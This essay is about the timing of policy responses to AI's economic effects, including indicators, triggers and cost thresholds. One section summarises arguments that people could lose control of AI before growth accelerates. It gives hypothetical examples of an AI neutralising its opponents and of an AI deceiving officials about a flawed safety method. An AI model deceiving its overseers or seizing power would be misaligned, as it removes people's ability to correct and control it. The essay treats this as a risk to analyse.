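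Some harms need a response earlier. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year, according to payroll data described in *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI is a major cause, help for these workers is already late. Companies that want to stay able to work without AI have to start preparing before their staff lose the necessary skills, which could happen well before anyone needs those skills again.

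### Four views of when to act

One view is that governments should wait until AI visibly changes growth or unemployment. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, comes close to this view. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, he objects to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". Waiting avoids spending money on problems that never arise, but it works only if governments can respond faster than the harm develops.

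Others would decide when to act based on AI's abilities, since these change before the economy does. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out policies that people with very different expectations of AI could support. These include independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems alone, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. Governments could adopt all of these while economic growth was still 2% a year.

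Tests of AI's abilities can give earlier warning than economic data, but the result depends on the test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research by itself. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

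Because of the adoption lag, even accurate tests of AI's abilities are little help in predicting when jobs will disappear. They are better suited to assessing dangers that a single AI system could cause, such as a serious cyberattack.

A third group wants to prepare for economic disruption without waiting for either kind of evidence. It includes the economists who organised the "We Must Act Now" statement in July 2026. Finally, some AI safety researchers worry mainly that people could lose control of AI before it has much effect on growth.

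### Losing control before growth accelerates

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, will probably come before faster economic growth. Advances in AI could cause both, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. He therefore sees no reason to expect them at the same time.

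AI could become a concern before it speeds up the world economy, partly because of cost. To speed up growth, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people, whereas a political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single AI that made it more powerful. Faster growth also requires new factories, product tests and time to win customers. An AI with harmful goals, however, might only have to convince officials that a flawed safety method had worked, and many respected people might already believe it had.

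In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government and a technology company build an AI that is roughly as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. This is too expensive to transform the economy, but the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. By Christiano's test this would be a slow takeoff, even though people had lost control before growth accelerated.

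Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, long before world growth picked up around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth in leading countries was already unusually fast by 1700. Even growth of 0.14% a year, which doubles output in about 500 years, was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, world output would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but typical estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, and that the example supports his argument less than he had thought.

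According to a later comment by Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. He argues that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so each generation of AI could be widely used before a much better one exists. This is plausible for software, but less so for hospitals or factories.

Growth could also be a late indicator for more familiar reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong version cited the initial costs of reorganising companies, and *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* cites regulation in industries such as housing and medicine.

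GDP can also give a signal too early. A government that watched only GDP could mistake a boom in data centre construction for the arrival of transformative AI, or overlook a dangerous system while the economy grew by only 2%.

Kokotajlo's argument gives good reason not to treat normal economic growth as evidence of safety, but it does not establish that people are likely to lose control of AI. Anyone who takes this risk seriously needs evidence about AI systems themselves, such as whether they deceive their operators or evade monitoring.

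One LessWrong reader concluded that people should work on what would matter in dangerous scenarios that could arrive soon, even if later ones are more likely. The lead-time calculation supports starting on the earlier scenarios first. With a lead time of three years, work on a harm with a 10% chance of arriving in 2030 has to start by 2027, while work on a harm with a 50% chance of arriving in 2045 can wait until 2042. The probability of each harm still matters for deciding how much to spend on it.

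### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement on AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios reported later that week that it had nearly 2,000 signatories.

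The text begins with the possibility that AI will become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The signatories then call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

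Signatories ranged politically from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. They also included senior figures at AI companies, such as OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to *Top economists, AI leaders warn of rapid economic upheaval*.

The list of signatories is evidence of broad concern, but not of agreement about growth. The text gives no growth rate or probability and proposes no specific policy. Daron Acemoglu signed it, though his 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. He wants to redirect AI development away from replacing people, which could be worthwhile even if growth stayed slow.

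Korinek addresses timing most directly, arguing that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This argument can be correct even if fast growth is unlikely, because it is about the time needed to prepare.

### Testing the case for early preparation

The case for preparing early assumes that harm could quickly follow the first clear signs of disruption, that institutions respond slowly, that preparation takes few resources, and that it can work before anyone knows how AI will change the economy.

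In Anthropic's extreme scenario, harm would follow quickly as the share of tasks done with AI rises from 7.5% at the start of 2028 to 30% two years later. In the modest scenario, little happens, so governments could wait much longer. The history of steam and electricity gives some reason to expect slow change. But early preparation makes sense if the risk of fast change is large enough to justify the cost, even if fast change is not the most likely outcome.

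Governments can respond quickly when they only need to expand an existing programme, but new programmes take years to set up. In March 2020, the US Congress approved an extra $600 a week for unemployed people about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. The United States created its public pension system in 1935 but did not pay the first monthly pensions until 1940.

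The 2020 payments also show how preparation can help. Congress chose a flat sum partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Some people therefore received more than they had earned at work, and many waited weeks for their money. Better computer systems would have allowed more precise support, and states could have bought them without predicting a pandemic.

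The cost of preparing depends on the policy. Suppose sudden job losses would cost 5% of a year's GDP, and better benefit systems would prevent 30% of that loss, or 1.5% of GDP. If the systems cost 0.1% of GDP, they are worth paying for when the chance of such job losses is above about 7% (0.1 ÷ 1.5).

But a government can also wait a year. Suppose it would then know for certain whether the job losses were coming, but starting late would halve the benefit. If p is the probability of the job losses, preparing now is better when

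1.5p − 0.1 > p × (0.75 − 0.1)

This requires a probability of about 12%. Being able to wait raises the threshold, but there is still a case for starting early. If a year's delay did almost no harm, waiting would nearly always be better.

A costly measure can fail the same test even if the harm it would prevent is certain. Suppose a restriction on AI prevented the same 1.5% loss but slowed growth by 0.2 percentage points a year for five years. Output would be 0.2% lower in the first year and 1% lower in the fifth, and the total cost would be about 3% of a year's GDP. A larger or irreversible harm could still justify the restriction.

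The last claim, that preparation can work under uncertainty, is true for faster benefit payments and better data, which would also help in an ordinary recession. Helping particular occupations in advance is harder. Lichtenberg describes the economist Torsten Slok's analysis of five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The measures differ most for the jobs that people usually consider most at risk, including telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

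A retraining programme based on one of these measures could therefore help the wrong people. Support for anyone who loses a job avoids this problem, though it misses graduates who have never been hired. The case for preparing early is strongest for flexible support and better information, and much weaker for detailed plans, because nobody can yet describe the economy they would be for.

### The costs of acting too early

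Cochrane thinks early intervention could do serious damage. He is glad nobody tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and believes policymakers destroyed nuclear power by steering it. If AI could greatly raise living standards, a rule that delays it by several years could do far more harm than it prevents.

Cochrane's examples concern control over a technology, so they are much more relevant to Acemoglu's proposal to redirect AI development than to measures such as better benefit systems. Redirecting AI requires someone to judge which uses will help workers, and AI that helps a worker today might replace that worker after a few improvements.

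Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy time, but they object when preserving existing jobs and institutions becomes a goal in itself. They cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who expect superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle to its use.

Kapoor and colleagues propose instead to improve the institutions that limit AI's benefits. In drug development, for example, they would ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could make clinical trials quicker. Such reforms would bring AI's benefits sooner, whereas most proposals for early action aim to limit its harms.

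They also want societies to become more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from shocks, and call this the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable AI to remain widely available, so making each system safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands would not be enough. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

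Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require an accurate forecast. A hospital that can operate without its computers is better protected against a cyberattack, a failed AI supplier and a power cut. But resilience works best against harms a society can recover from. It offers much less protection if people permanently lose control of AI, so preventing that requires separate measures.

### Policies that start automatically

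A government can shorten its lead time by agreeing on a response in advance and passing it as a law that takes effect only when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, this removes the 18 months needed for agreement. If officials also set up the payment systems beforehand, they save most of the following year, leaving mainly the six months needed to notice the problem.

The government could then respond in mid-2029 and still be ready by January 2030. By then, AI would be doing more than 17% of tasks in the extreme scenario and little more than 3% in the modest one, a difference much easier to detect than that between 2.6% and 1.6%. Politicians would have to decide early, but the government would spend most of the money only if the threshold were crossed.

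Such policies already exist. One US programme adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in a state when at least 5% of its insured workers are claiming benefits and that share is at least 20% above its average for the same period of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months.

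Sahm's threshold would work well in the extreme scenario, in which unemployment rises by about eight percentage points. It could miss the substantial scenario, in which unemployment rises from 3.8% to 4.6%, because even if the whole increase came in the last two years, it would average only 0.4 points a year. A threshold for cognitive workers would probably work in that scenario, since their unemployment rises by 1.6 points, or 0.8 a year on the same assumption.

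A threshold can also be crossed for reasons unrelated to AI. This matters little for unemployment benefits, because people need money whatever the cause. It matters more for a policy aimed at AI, such as a tax on AI profits. The government could start such a policy only if unemployment and productivity rise together, which is less typical of ordinary recessions. But this rule would fail if companies replaced workers with AI that saved them little money.

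A lower threshold for concern leaves more time to respond but produces more false alarms, so choosing one means deciding whether a late response or a false alarm is worse. False alarms are acceptable for temporary income support, because the government can stop it when conditions improve. Restrictions that would be hard to reverse need stronger evidence.

### Indicators to watch

The table lists possible indicators for the United States. The thresholds are illustrations, not official proposals. Delays run from the end of the period that the data cover. Most are short, but it can take a year or more to distinguish a trend from normal variation.

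| Indicator | Recent value | Possible threshold | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations | Falling more than 4% a year (July 2026) | Employment of workers over 30 in the same occupations falls 2% in a year | Near real time |
| Unemployment, all workers | 4.2% (June 2026) | Three-month average is half a point above its 12-month low | About 1 week |
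| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% (starting value in Anthropic's model) | Three-month average is half a point above its 12-month low | About 1 week |
| Output per hour | Up 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Up at least 4% in a year | About 5 weeks, then revisions |
| GDP | Growing at an annual rate of 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) | Up at least 5% in a year | About 4 weeks, then revisions |
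| Labour share | About 60%, by convention | Falls 2 points in two years | About 5 weeks, then revisions |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% (estimate for mid-2026) | 4% by January 2028 | No official series; the latest estimate used some data about 9 months old |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | 3 times that pace | A few weeks; no regular schedule |
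| AI's ability to do open-ended research | Expert reviewers rejected AI agents' papers (2026) | Reviewers accept AI papers as often as human ones | No regular schedule |
| Ability to work without AI | No national data | An essential service could not operate for a week without AI | Requires new tests |
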